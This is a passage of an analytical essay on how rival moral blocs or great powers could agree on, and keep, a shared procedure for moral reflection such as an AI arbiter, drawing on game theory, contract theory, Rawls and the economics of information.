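Harsanyi's and Rawls's choosers pursue their interests, but the blocs' ratings partly express beliefs about right and wrong, and the argument suits these less well. If A and B are both hungry, A can admit that bread is as good for B as for A. But if A believes that B's way of life is an atrocity, A will think B's rating of 9 for procedure Y reflects a moral mistake. A member of A may grant that they could have been born into B, but add that they would then have been wrong and should have been stopped. Averaging the ratings gives true and false convictions the same weight, and people who think they know which are true may see no reason to accept that.

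Outcome ignorance has a different weakness. A party that has seen no forecast still knows its own values and normally thinks them correct. If it also believes that a procedure is good at finding the truth, it will expect the procedure to vindicate it, which is in effect a favourable forecast. Two parties with opposite sincere beliefs will therefore both expect to win, even if neither is biased. Bias can make this worse. Vermeule quotes research by Babcock and Loewenstein in which people's judgements of what is fair leaned towards their own interests.

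This can make agreement easier, as it did for Yudkowsky's two hostile groups. Suppose parties P and Q hold opposite views. Each is 90% sure of its own view and, independently, 80% sure that a proposed procedure is sound, meaning that it always finds the truth. An unsound procedure is no better than a coin toss. Each party therefore puts its chance of winning at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. If winning is worth 9 points and losing 1, each expects about 7.6 points and will gladly agree to the procedure. Together they expect about 15 points, although their actual total will be only 10. The same confidence makes a compromise harder, since each would turn down a guaranteed 5 points.

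Now suppose P loses. P had estimated an 8% chance that the procedure would be sound and reject its view, and a 10% chance that it would be unsound and reject it. After the verdict, P should therefore raise its probability that the procedure was unsound from 20% to 10/18, or about 56%. If P had begun only 60% sure of its view, that probability would have risen only to about 24%. This conclusion follows from what P believed when it signed, so P need not be a bad loser to reach it. P can say in good faith that somebody packed the assembly or that the computation was flawed, and can demand another attempt.

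Strong evidence that the procedure was sound would reduce this suspicion. The parties could test an assembly or an AI system beforehand on factual questions with known answers, but they have no agreed answers to the moral questions that divide them.

Forethought describes a bargain over whether moral truths exist, which can work without either side being overconfident. Ava would be strongly motivated to do good if it turned out that they do, so she especially wants resources in that case. Ben's motives do not depend on the answer. They agree that Ben will pay Ava if an AI arbiter later concludes that moral truths exist, and that Ava will pay Ben if it concludes that they don't. Even if they agree about the odds, they can find terms that suit both, because Ava values resources much more if moral truths exist. They would choose the AI model, the wording of the question and some tests of fairness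 in advance, and cancel the deal if the arbiter reached no conclusion.

Forethought concedes that the choice of model and prompt "itself becomes a negotiation", but thinks the parties should be able to settle it while nobody knows the answer. If Ava and Ben could forecast what each model would conclude, Ava would argue for one that finds moral truths and Ben for one that doesn't. Their agreement depends on outcome ignorance as much as the blocs' does.

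### Veil rules in the American constitution

Vermeule asked how an actual constitution can keep self-interested officials uncertain about who will gain from their decisions. Everyday examples of such "veil rules" include the blind trust, which keeps a financial regulator from knowing which decisions will raise the value of their own shares, and the screen that hides musicians from an orchestra's judges. Officials usually know their own identities, so constitutional veil rules have to produce outcome ignorance, which is uncertainty about who will benefit from a decision.

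One way to do this is to require laws to be general. Vermeule invents a statute that would put to death "anyone named Vermeule who hereafter steals from another". Legislators with other surnames could vote for it safely, but a law against all future thieves might one day apply to their friends. A law that punished everyone who had stolen in the past would be general too, but legislators would know whether they and their allies had ever stolen, so the law must also apply only to future acts. By the same reasoning, the three blocs would do better to adopt one procedure for all moral questions, including those nobody has raised yet, than to choose one for their current dispute.

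Another method is to make decisions last. George Mason told the Constitutional Convention of 1787 that the wealthy should protect the rights of every class, because within a few years their descendants would be spread through the lowest classes. Vermeule doubts that such arguments persuade people. Anyone who cares much more about the near future than the distant future will still choose what benefits them now. Mason's fellow delegates often did so, and had to settle several major questions by open bargaining between large and small states.

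Lasting rules are also easy to evade. A decision can be so narrow that it never binds anyone again, as when the Supreme Court limited its reasoning in *Bush v. Gore* (2000) to "the present circumstances". Later officials can also reinterpret an inconvenient precedent. If today's officials foresee this, they have little reason to be moderate. In Vermeule's example, Republicans considering whether to impeach a Democratic president might hold back for fear of setting a precedent against their own party. But if they expect future Democrats to explain away whatever precedent they set, holding back would restrain only their own side.

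Moral convictions weaken Mason's argument further. A rich man can be persuaded that his grandchildren may be poor, and he will want the law to be kind to them if they are. But a devout man who can be persuaded that his grandchildren may lose his faith may want the law to bring them back to it rather than suit them as they are. A longer-lasting rule then raises the stakes for him without making him less certain which result he wants.

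Vermeule's remaining method is delay. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays any rise in congressional pay until after the next election of representatives, so members who are unsure of keeping their seats cannot tell whether they or the rivals who replace them will get the money. Similarly, the blocs could agree that a verdict would take effect only thirty years after the procedure delivers it. As Vermeule says, delay takes advantage of people's inability to predict their long-term interests. It does not create that uncertainty, so it would work less well if AI systems could forecast further ahead.

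Veil rules are rare partly because officials who know less make worse decisions. If every law took effect ten years late, Vermeule observes, the country would always live under laws that badly informed legislators had passed a decade earlier. He puts more weight on the loss of motivation. Self-interest strongly motivates people, and those who can't tell what they stand to gain tend to do less. This suited the framers of the constitution when they dealt with Congress, which they thought too active, but they wanted an energetic president and placed almost no veil rules on the office. The blocs could also do less under outcome ignorance, which gives them little to fight over and little reason to finish choosing a procedure.

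### When losers turn to the rules

A party that dislikes a verdict can attack the rule that produced it. The political scientist William Riker developed this point in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), starting from mathematical results suggesting that majority voting rarely has a stable winner. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, his study of the 1787 convention, he notes that a committee of eleven contains more than a thousand possible winning coalitions. If its members judge by several standards at once, some other majority prefers an alternative to almost any outcome that one majority could adopt.

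Z looked stable in the original table because it beats both X and Y by two blocs to one. Adding just one option, procedure W, removes that stability. A and B prefer W to Z, A and C prefer X to W, and B and C prefer Z to X. Whichever procedure the blocs have adopted, two of them can now agree to replace it.

Some political scientists had hoped that institutions would settle disputes that preferences could not, because a rule about who may propose what, and in which order, can stop the cycle. Riker replied that people choose institutions too, and called institutions congealed tastes. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *egypt and social choice* (2011), he expects people who keep losing under a set of rules to try to change them, often successfully, and describes rules as "just more alternatives in the policy space". The three blocs' dispute over X, Y and Z can therefore return as a dispute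 over how to choose among them, and then over who may decide how to choose.

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, thought Riker's conclusions were too gloomy for political science, but they agreed that losers have strong reasons to upset a settlement. In their account, losers can leave, introduce new options or remove old ones, change the terms in which people compare the options, rewrite the voting rule, or take the decision to another body. Shepsle (2016) later gave examples of members of the United States Congress changing their own rules or breaking them.

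Fiorina and Shepsle also show that a stable option may never win. In their example, four voters choose among five options, and any change needs three votes. Four of the options defeat one another in a cycle. None of them can defeat the fifth, but it cannot defeat any of them either, so the group ends up with it only by starting there. An even-handed procedure could likewise survive every challenge if it were the default but otherwise never be adopted, which gives the parties a reason to fight over the default.

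Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning offers some hope here. People usually find it harder to foresee whom a general rule will favour than whom a single decision will, so they may agree on the rule after failing to agree on the decision. Riker thought that the instability of institutions differs from that of tastes mainly in taking longer to appear, because losers discover that a rule works against them only after a series of defeats. With reliable forecasts of outcomes, losers could discover this before anyone had used the rule.

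## Theory: agreeing early, and keeping the agreement once forecasts arrive

If losers can tell in advance that a rule will go against them, the natural remedy is to agree on the rule before anyone can predict who will lose. This requires parties who are willing to sign without knowing how they will fare, and to keep their word once they learn what they will lose. In his March 2026 essay on early agreements for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse gives a mathematical argument for signing as soon as possible, but he is much less sure that the parties would keep their word.

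### A bargain between two powers

In the essay's main example, the United States and China are approaching an intelligence explosion. Unless they make a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can take almost everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will keep 1. Both sides agree that the United States will win with probability p. They can instead sign a treaty that divides the 10,000 units.

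Forethought assumes that each side's utility is the logarithm, to base 10, of the resources it controls. Every tenfold increase is then worth the same, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0. The United States therefore expects a utility of 4p from the contest, which is what it would get from a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. For China the amount is 10^(4(1−p)). Economists call these amounts certainty equivalents. A treaty benefits both sides if it gives each of them more than its certainty equivalent. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both have received that minimum:

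S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an equal split at any p between about 0.08 and 0.92. They don't need to agree on the odds. If each were 90% confident of winning, each would demand 3,981 units, and the total would still be under 10,000.

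The surplus tends to shrink as information arrives. Two sides that use all the information they have cannot expect p to drift in a particular direction, because they would have adjusted it already. Suppose the odds are even and a forecast is due that will move p to either 0.9 or 0.1. The surplus will be 6,016 in both cases, so waiting for the forecast reduces it by 3,784 units. Waiting also reduces the surplus on average when news might bring the odds closer to even. If p is 0.9 and the next report is equally likely to move it to 0.99 or 0.81, the surplus will become either 879 or 8,256. The average is about 4,568, less than the present 6,016. The same holds at every starting point because S(p) is concave, meaning its graph bends downwards, so a move away from even odds loses more than an equal move towards them gains.

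The stronger side may still prefer to wait. Suppose the two powers always share the surplus equally. If they agree now, at p = 0.9, the United States gets about 6,990 units and China 3,010. If they wait for the report just described, the United States will get either 9,560 or 5,866, and it values that gamble as much as about 7,490 guaranteed units. China will get either 440 or 4,134, which it values as much as only about 1,350 guaranteed units. China can therefore offer the United States 7,500 units now and keep 2,500, and both will prefer this to waiting. Forethought concludes that both sides should want the earliest possible deal, even if one of them is already well ahead.

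### From resources to reflection procedures

Each power in the model may spend its share as it likes, whereas a reflection procedure normally produces one verdict for everybody. To apply the model, the parties need something other than a share to agree on. They could agree that each party may follow its own procedure with its own resources, as in Christiano's scheme. They could also agree on a compromise procedure such as Z, but then they must know that it is a compromise, which they can't under complete outcome ignorance.

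The parties must also know what will happen if they fail to agree. If the blocs know about Z and would get X or Y at random without an agreement, A refuses to sign, because the gamble is worth 5.5 to A on average. This assumes the ratings already account for the blocs' attitudes to risk.

Suppose instead that the ratings measure how much of the future each bloc would approve of, and that each bloc's utility is the square root of its rating. The gamble between X and Y is worth as much to A as a guaranteed rating of 4.9, and as much to B as a guaranteed 4, and all three blocs sign. Whether ignorance produces an agreement therefore depends on how quickly a bloc loses interest in further gains once it has some of what it wants.

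### Parties that value every unit equally

Forethought's model uses logarithmic utility, which assumes that each additional unit matters much less to a side as it gains more. If utility is instead the number of units a side controls, and p is the United States' chance of winning, the contest is worth 10,000p + (1 − p) to the United States and 10,000(1 − p) + p to China. These add up to 10,001 whatever p is. A treaty can divide only 10,000 units, so the surplus is −1, because the loser keeps one extra unit if there is no treaty. The two sides therefore have nothing to gain from a deal at any odds, and waiting does them no harm.

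Other utility functions fill in the range. The figures below are for even odds, with r for the resources a side controls.

| Utility | Least each side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ r | 100 | 9,800 |
| √r | 2,550 | 4,900 |
| r | 5,000.5 | −1 |
| r² | 7,071 | −4,142 |

A government that mostly wants its citizens to be safe and rich might belong near the top of this table, since a small part of the universe would be enough. Someone who thinks that twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good belongs in the third row, as does a movement that wants as many worlds as possible to follow its creed. A movement that sees little value in a future it must share with unbelievers belongs in the last row, and would rather gamble on getting the whole universe than divide it. The parties with the strongest interest in where moral reflection leads are probably nearest the bottom, and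 for them, not knowing who will win is a weak reason to compromise.

They might also compromise to avoid the losses from fighting. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the resources, the winner would get 9,000 units, and a treaty between two sides with linear utility would save 999 units whatever their odds of winning. This saving doesn't shrink as forecasts arrive, so it gives them a reason to agree before they fight, but not before they know who would win.

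A deal is also possible if only one side has linear utility, though the terms will probably favour that side. At even odds, the linear side would insist on at least 5,000.5 units, while an opponent with logarithmic utility would settle for anything over 100. Each party therefore has a reason to seem more fanatical than it is.

### Wagers on moral questions

Deals like the one between Ava and Ben, who agreed to let an AI arbiter decide whether moral truths exist, can work even for people with linear utility. In Forethought's numerical version, the deal depends on whether totalism is correct. Totalism is roughly the view that a world is better the more total well-being it contains, and it has a 10% chance of being correct. Without the deal, Ava and Ben will each have 50 units either way, but Ava believes a unit will do a hundred times as much good if totalism is correct. Ben agrees to give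 her all 50 of his units if it is, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4, and Ava's expected impact, by her own measure, rises from 545 to about 1,040.

Ava can at most double her impact this way, because Ben has only 50 units to sell. With many trading partners, she could put everything she owns into the 10% case, and her impact would rise about ninefold. Two great powers of similar size would be in the same position as Ava and Ben, so each could at most double its impact.

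Rival creeds could make the same kind of wager. Suppose A and B have 50 units each, think the arbiter is equally likely to vindicate either view, and regard a unit as worth ten times as much if their own view is vindicated. If they agree that the winner will take all 100 units, each side's expected value rises from 275 to 500. This puts the whole future under one view, the opposite of what a power-sharing treaty would do. The wager also assumes that the loser will care less about resources after losing. A bloc that loses and concludes that the arbiter made a mistake will want its 50 units as much as before.

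A forecast of the arbiter's verdict would prevent these deals if it came before signing, and would give one party a motive to back out if it came afterwards. If Ben learned after signing that the chance of a totalist verdict was 90%, he would expect to end up with 5.6 units, compared with 50 if he had never signed. Individuals can guard against this by depositing their stakes with a third party. But Forethought points out that nobody can deposit wealth they don't have yet, and that common-law courts generally won't enforce a transfer of income expected from a contract that does not exist. Great powers have no court above them to enforce a deal.

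### When the forecasts arrive after signing

If the blocs have agreed on Z and then see the table, A can gain 4 points by leaving for X, and B can gain the same by leaving for Y. A doesn't need to trust the forecast much. If it thinks X will give it either 9 or 2, it does better on average by leaving whenever the probability of getting 9 is above 3/7, or about 43%. But A only gets the 9 if it can make the other blocs abide by X's verdict, so a weak bloc with the same motive may have to stay with Z.

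The agreement could also end because all three blocs consent to replace it, or because two of them outvote the third, if the terms allow amendment by majority. A safeguard against one of these endings may not prevent the others.

Repeated dealings offer some protection against a bloc that leaves on its own. Suppose the blocs face a new moral question every year and settle each one by the same compromise. A can gain g points this year by breaking the agreement. B and C will respond by refusing to cooperate again, which will cost A b points in every later year. If A values a point next year at δ points now, where δ is less than 1, its future loss is δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). The agreement is self-enforcing for A if

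g ≤ δb/(1 − δ)

With g = 4 and b = 1, δ must be at least 0.8. If the blocs gained more from cooperation, with b = 2, a δ of two-thirds would be enough. δ also depends on the chance that the relationship will continue. If A values next year's points at 0.95 but sees only an 80% chance that there will be a next year, its δ is 0.76. That is below the 0.8 needed when b = 1, so A will leave.

A single irreversible choice fails this condition however patient A is. B and C have no later decisions in which to punish A, so the right-hand side is zero and any gain is enough for A to break the agreement. Patience may even increase A's incentive to break it, because a bloc that cares about the distant future will put more weight on living permanently under the verdict it prefers.

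*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore 2007) argues that moral philosophers who rely on a veil of ignorance often neglect enforcement. In its version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0. Each player gets more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so rational players will not cooperate if they play only once. Binmore, a game theorist, thinks human fairness resembles bargaining behind a veil, but that people act fairly because others punish them if they don't. Hunter-gatherers who share meat will hoard it if they expect to get away with it. He adds that this sense of fairness evolved for small everyday problems, such as who goes through a door first, which makes it a doubtful basis for a settlement of humanity's values.

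### Sharing without a court

Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studied how much risk two people can share when nobody will enforce their promises. Each receives a random income in every period, and their incomes always add up to 1. A person with a high income may give some of it to the other, hoping for help later. If either fails to pay, the harshest credible punishment is that they never share again. An arrangement survives only if, in every period and whatever their incomes, each would rather pay than keep the money and live without help from then on.

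In one of his examples, one person receives an income of 1 and the other receives 0, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. Utility is the square root of consumption, and δ is 0.5. Equal sharing fails because a person who has just received 1 can expect a lifetime utility of 1.41 from sharing equally for ever and 1.5 from keeping everything. It would last if δ were at least about 0.59. At 0.5, the pair can still sustain a less generous arrangement in which the lucky person keeps 0.64 and hands over 0.36.

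*Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1996) shows that full sharing is easier to sustain when people are more patient or more averse to risk. In the long run, incomplete sharing is never the best arrangement for people who are patient enough, and always the best for people who are not. The proofs assume some risk aversion. With linear utility, the lucky person would never hand over anything at any discount factor δ below 1, so people would have no reason to keep such an agreement or to sign it.

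Partial sharing might also keep the blocs together. After the leak, B and C could let A have its way on enough questions that it would no longer gain by leaving. This requires a verdict they can adjust by degrees, which may not be possible with a single ruling on, say, whether to replace human beings with digital minds.

B and C could also be wrong to assume that A would leave alone. In *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, Bold criticises earlier models for assuming that a whole group can coordinate but a breakaway subgroup cannot. In the example of the blocs, A and B could leave together for procedure W, which gives them 8 each and C only 1. A and B would each gain 3 points and keep the partner whose cooperation they most need, so C's refusal to work with them might not worry them much.

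### Changing the agreement by consent or by vote

The three blocs would not all agree to leave Z for X or Y. Moving to X, B would lose 4 points and C would lose 3, while A would gain only 4, too little to compensate them even if the blocs could transfer points to each other. If they had committed to X instead, B and C would together gain 7 by moving to Z, enough to compensate A for its loss of 4. When everyone must consent and compensation is possible, renegotiation tends to replace bad agreements but not good ones.

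Renegotiation can also weaken the threats that hold an agreement together. B and C may threaten to stop cooperating if A breaks the compromise, but carrying out that threat would hurt them too. If A then apologises and proposes a fresh start, they may do better to accept. If A expects this, the threat won't deter A. Economists disagree about whether parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate. Schmitz (2005) reports that some, especially those who study incomplete contracts, think real parties often can't, while others propose changes to institutions that would let them.

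Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, assume that the parties can keep an early contract, and ask how much it should settle. They treat a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties promise to ignore everything not on the list, and later bargain freely over the outcomes on it. For example, a concert promoter and a pianist might fix the fee a year ahead but leave the music open. A longer list makes them more likely to find something that suits the circumstances, but it also gives them more to argue about, and someone who expects to lose the argument may not invest in the project.

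In one example, a buyer must spend money in advance to use a part worth 20. The seller's cost will be 10 or 16, with equal probability. If the parties fix the price at 10, they trade only when the cost is 10, and the buyer expects a gain of 5 before subtracting the advance spending. If they allow any price from 10 to 16, they always trade, and their combined expected gain rises from 5 to 7. But the seller can then bargain for 15 even when the cost is 10, so the buyer expects only 4.5. A buyer who must spend 4.8 in advance will not go ahead on these terms. The parties may therefore choose the fixed price and accept that they will miss a worthwhile trade half the time. They may also choose a compromise that is never ideal, such as a promise to play Mozart when the best choice will always be either Bach or Shostakovich.

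If the blocs agree to consider only the original three procedures, they could allow a majority vote even after the forecasts arrive and still keep Z, which survives a vote against X or Y but loses to W. The right to add options could matter more than the size of the majority required. Requiring unanimity would also keep W out, since C would refuse, but it would make a badly chosen procedure just as hard to replace.

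Hart and Moore advise parties to fix the terms on which their interests directly conflict, such as the price, before those on which they partly agree, such as the quality of the music. Following this advice, the blocs would settle whose views count, and how much, and leave the timetable and the choice of witnesses until later. Forecasts make this division unreliable, because once A knows that a particular order of witnesses favours it, the timetable becomes as contentious as the voting weights.

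Hart and Moore also assume that either party can stop a trade by refusing to cooperate, and that no outsider can tell who was to blame. A could stop an assembly or a long reflection in the same way, by disputing every witness and every summary of the evidence, and nobody could prove that it had broken the agreement.

### Promises that people can keep

Rawls tried to deal with disappointed parties by limiting what they may promise. He used the term "strains of commitment" for the difficulty of keeping an agreement that turns out badly. Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, quotes his rule that the parties "cannot enter into agreements that may have consequences they cannot accept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that their agreement is final, and that nobody may sign while planning to break or reopen it if things go wrong. They must choose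 principles they could willingly support from any position in society. Rawls thought this counted against utilitarianism, which may ask the worst-off to give up their prospects so that people who are already better off can have more.

By this standard the blocs should prefer Z to W. C could hardly promise in good faith to support W, which might leave it with 1, whereas every bloc gets at least 5 from Z. Maximin also favors Z, but Rawls's reason here is that people must be able to keep their promises, which matters even to someone who likes taking risks.

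A's position after the leak is harder for Rawls to deal with, because the strains of commitment mostly concern people whose outcome is intolerable, while A has a tolerable outcome and wants a better one. Rawls relies on A's sense of justice to keep it loyal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, his parties assume that everyone will comply perfectly with the principles they choose. His argument therefore helps identify agreements that people could keep, but it doesn't protect against someone who can keep an agreement and decides not to. We would need experiments to find out how many people would decide not to.

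For blocs with strong moral convictions, the rule may forbid more than W. Rawls thought that people who would gamble with their freedom to practise their religion do not understand what it is to have a religion. If A sees Y's verdict as an atrocity, A cannot sincerely promise to support whatever the chosen procedure concludes. Guaranteeing each bloc's way of life before reflection begins would put less strain on everyone, but it would also protect some of the convictions that the blocs meant to examine.

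### Ways to make a treaty hold

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful parties have often broken their agreements, so how a deal is enforced matters as much as its terms. Forethought proposes several remedies, which the parties could combine.

The powers could agree in stages. An initial treaty might cover only the resources they could use in the next twenty years, with a promise to negotiate again before it expires. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, provided for a review after thirty years. Stages limit the damage from a mistake and give the parties later rounds in which to punish a breach. But Forethought warns that a side that has grown stronger will demand better terms at the next negotiation, and that both sides may race to be stronger by then.

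A known final stage also makes the agreement harder to keep. Suppose the blocs apply Z to a tenth of the future at a time. By breaking the agreement in any stage, A gains 0.4 points in that stage and loses 0.1 in each later one. It will therefore cooperate through the sixth stage and leave in the seventh. If B and C foresee this, cooperation will end in the seventh stage anyway, so A has nothing to lose by leaving in the sixth. The same reasoning applies to the fifth, and so on back to the start. Staged terms work better if nobody knows which stage will be the last, and if there is always at least an 80% chance of another.

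Forethought's proposal for balanced growth has no fixed end. The two powers expand at the same rate, watch each other, and retaliate against small violations. This works if each can observe the other's strength, if no single violation is decisive, and if both are patient. They might agree to keep themselves vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences. Forethought worries that a country could secretly develop the technology it needs to break away.

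Secret reflection would be even harder to detect, since A could run a computed extrapolation in any data centre. But a verdict changes nothing until somebody acts on it, so the blocs would do better to monitor the power to carry out a verdict, such as control of armies or spacecraft, than to look for the computation.

AI systems might let the parties bind themselves to a treaty. Each side could give an AI system authority to retaliate against a breach in proportion to its size, even when retaliation no longer served that side's interests. Each side could also install a system that would damage that side if it broke the treaty. Inspectors from the other side would have to confirm that the systems worked this way. Forethought recognises that this brings back the original monitoring problem.

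The penalties would have to be severe. A gains 4 points by leaving Z, so if a system detects a breach with probability d, the penalty must be at least 4/d points. With an 80% chance of detection this is 5 points, and with a 50% chance it is 8, which would leave A with 1. If the chance is below 44%, no penalty is enough, because it would have to exceed the 9 points A has. A system that nobody can switch off would also stop the blocs from correcting a mistake they all recognised. Forethought suggests clauses that would void ill-informed deals, but a losing bloc could try to use such a clause to escape.

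The remaining remedy is joint enforcement. The powers could build an impartial military force controlled by AI systems they designed together, or increasingly merge their functions until neither could easily act alone. A human world police would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture, but Forethought hopes that AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, though it describes no working example. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some combination of remedies would succeed, but leaders might find the best ones too strange to rely on.

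In the forum discussion of Forethought's essay, a commenter called OscarD went further, proposing that the United States and China build one superintelligent AI together, agree on a process of moral reflection for it, and train it on both Western and Chinese texts. Like Yudkowsky's two hostile groups, each side would expect the process to vindicate its own view. The proposal could therefore attract even parties with linear utility. If each is 70% confident that joint reflection would favour it, each expects 7,000 units from the project, compared with about 5,000 from an even contest.

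OscarD thought that a joint AI would also solve the enforcement problem, since it would carry out the result itself, but it could do this only after taking control. The two powers would have to test the system while building it, and the tests would amount to outcome forecasts. A power that saw the half-trained system leaning towards its rival's view could still withdraw. Michael Dickens replied that governments able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there was a broad consensus on how to do so safely. Such an agreement might also delay the forecasts, but it too would need to be enforced.

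Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in the same Forethought discussion that the parties should agree now only on general principles of exchange, and should trust wiser successors to interpret them fairly. He suspected that wise deals would look quite different from any in the essay. Vague principles are easier to agree on and leave room to correct mistakes. But this is a very loose contract in Hart and Moore's terms, and the parties will argue about its meaning once they know which interpretation favours them. To avoid that, they would also have to choose the interpreter early, before anyone could predict how it would rule.

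## Theory: what is lost by choosing a procedure blind

Parties who choose an interpreter or a procedure before anyone can predict its rulings also choose it before anyone can see whether it works. Outcome forecasts can set the blocs against each other, but all the blocs can also learn from them that a procedure would end in disaster. Decision theorists have proved that free information never makes a rational person worse off on average, but economists have shown that it can make a group worse off.

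### Free information for one person

The statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 paper that free information never lowers a rational person's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Both wanted to explain why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less.

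Suppose a person must choose one of several acts and can first make an observation. If they look, they can pick whichever act is best given what they see. If they don't, they must pick one act to cover every possibility. Write P(Eₖ) for the probability that the observation gives result Eₖ, and U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) for the expected utility of act Aⱼ given that result. Then

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) U(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

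The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing blind. The left side cannot be smaller, because someone who looks can still choose the act they would have chosen blind. For example, a bettor who gives a horse an even chance expects to gain nothing from a $1 bet at even odds. If a free tip will move that chance to either 70% or 30%, the bettor can wait for the tip and bet only if it is favourable, for an expected gain of 20 cents.

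Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out what the proof assumes. Looking must have no drawbacks of its own, the person must revise their probabilities by Bayes's rule, and looking must not affect anything on which the success of the acts depends. Ahmed and Salow also argue that the theorem can fail when observations are blurred. A glance at an unmarked dial with sixty positions might narrow the pointer's position to the true number and its two neighbours. The neighbours are even if the true number is odd, and odd if it is even, so anyone who glances and then bets on whichever of odd or even seems likelier will lose every time. Philosophers dispute whether perception works like this. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. This difficulty is more common, since hardly anyone has an exact probability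 that a long reflection would go well.

The assumption that looking changes nothing else does not hold for the blocs. If A reads the forecasts, B and C may act differently once they find out, and A will bargain differently too.

### Information that destroys insurance

*The Private and Social Value of Information*, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971), shows that information can be valuable to one person but useless to the community as a whole. In one example, identical people will each have 200 units of corn in one possible future and 80 in another. Someone who secretly learns that the better future is coming can sell their worthless claims to corn in the other future and end up with 333 units. If everyone learns the news together, nobody will buy those claims and each person still gets 200. Each of the three blocs could likewise have good reason to obtain a forecast even if they would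 all do better without one.

Public information can also do harm. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry, and a neighbour will do the reverse. Wet and dry summers are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the sacks they receive. If they agree to share equally, each gets 50 sacks and a utility of 7.07. If a reliable weather forecast comes out before they agree, the lucky farmer has no selfish reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none. The expected utility is 5, the same as from a certain 25 sacks, so each would give up as many as 25 of their 50 shared sacks to prevent the forecast.

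This loss of insurance is now called the Hirshleifer effect. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, shows that better information makes everyone worse off if the economy's total demand matches that of one imaginary person who owns all its wealth.

The conclusion can change if people can use the information to produce more. Suppose the forecast lets the unlucky farmer plant a hardier crop and harvest 18 sacks. Without any sharing, each farmer's expected utility is now 7.12, slightly better than sharing in ignorance. *The Two Faces of Information* analyses the same trade-off for a whole economy. In its model, public information helps people protect themselves but weakens their ability to insure one another. The farmers do best if they agree to share before they hear the forecast, which gives each of them 59 sacks and a utility of 7.68. Hirshleifer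 also found that people who have already traded have no reason to fear an announcement that merely redistributes wealth.

Both results apply to reflection procedures, but to different parts of a forecast. News about which bloc will win redistributes influence and can destroy a compromise, as Hirshleifer's analysis predicts. News that a procedure is broken is useful to every bloc, like the warning that saves part of a harvest. Hirshleifer also distinguishes foreknowledge of things that time will reveal anyway, such as tomorrow's weather, from discovery of things that stay hidden unless someone looks. Running a procedure will make the winner obvious, but a fault may never come to light, because the verdict may shape the values of the people who later judge it. The earlier comparison, in which a blind pick averaged 13 points and procedure Z scored 15, left out this danger because every procedure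 in it worked.

The blocs might not even want to stay ignorant. Hirshleifer imagines owners who jointly pay $100 to stage a horse race whose result is worth $5 to society, because each is convinced their own horse is fastest. Blocs with opposite moral convictions could commission a forecast for the same reason, each expecting it to vindicate them.

### What a verdict reveals about a procedure

People often judge a method of moral reasoning by its conclusions. If a principle implies that a judge should hang an innocent man to calm a mob, most people conclude that something is wrong with the principle. Rawls called the general method reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises principles to fit their judgements about particular cases, and those judgements to fit the principles, until the two agree. Parties who commit to a procedure without seeing any of its verdicts can examine its principles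 but can't check them against cases.

Suppose the blocs think a procedure is 80% likely to be sound. They also think a broken procedure would endorse some atrocity 30% of the time and a sound one 1% of the time. If the forecast shows the procedure endorsing an atrocity, the probability that it is sound falls to 0.008/(0.008 + 0.06), or about 12%.

But present judgements may be what needs correcting, as they were for Yudkowsky's American of 1800. If a sound procedure would shock its sponsors 20% of the time, because they are badly mistaken on 20% of the questions, the same calculation puts the probability that the procedure is sound after a shock at 0.16/(0.16 + 0.06), or about 73%. How much the sponsors can infer from a shock depends on how often they are wrong, which is one of the things they wanted to learn from the procedure.

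Physicists have a similar problem. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, quotes Richard Feynman's account of physicists who measured the charge of the electron after Robert Millikan. They looked harder for mistakes when their number was well above Millikan's than when it was close to his. Assemblies whose members look for errors only in unwelcome verdicts would drift towards accepted opinion in the same way.

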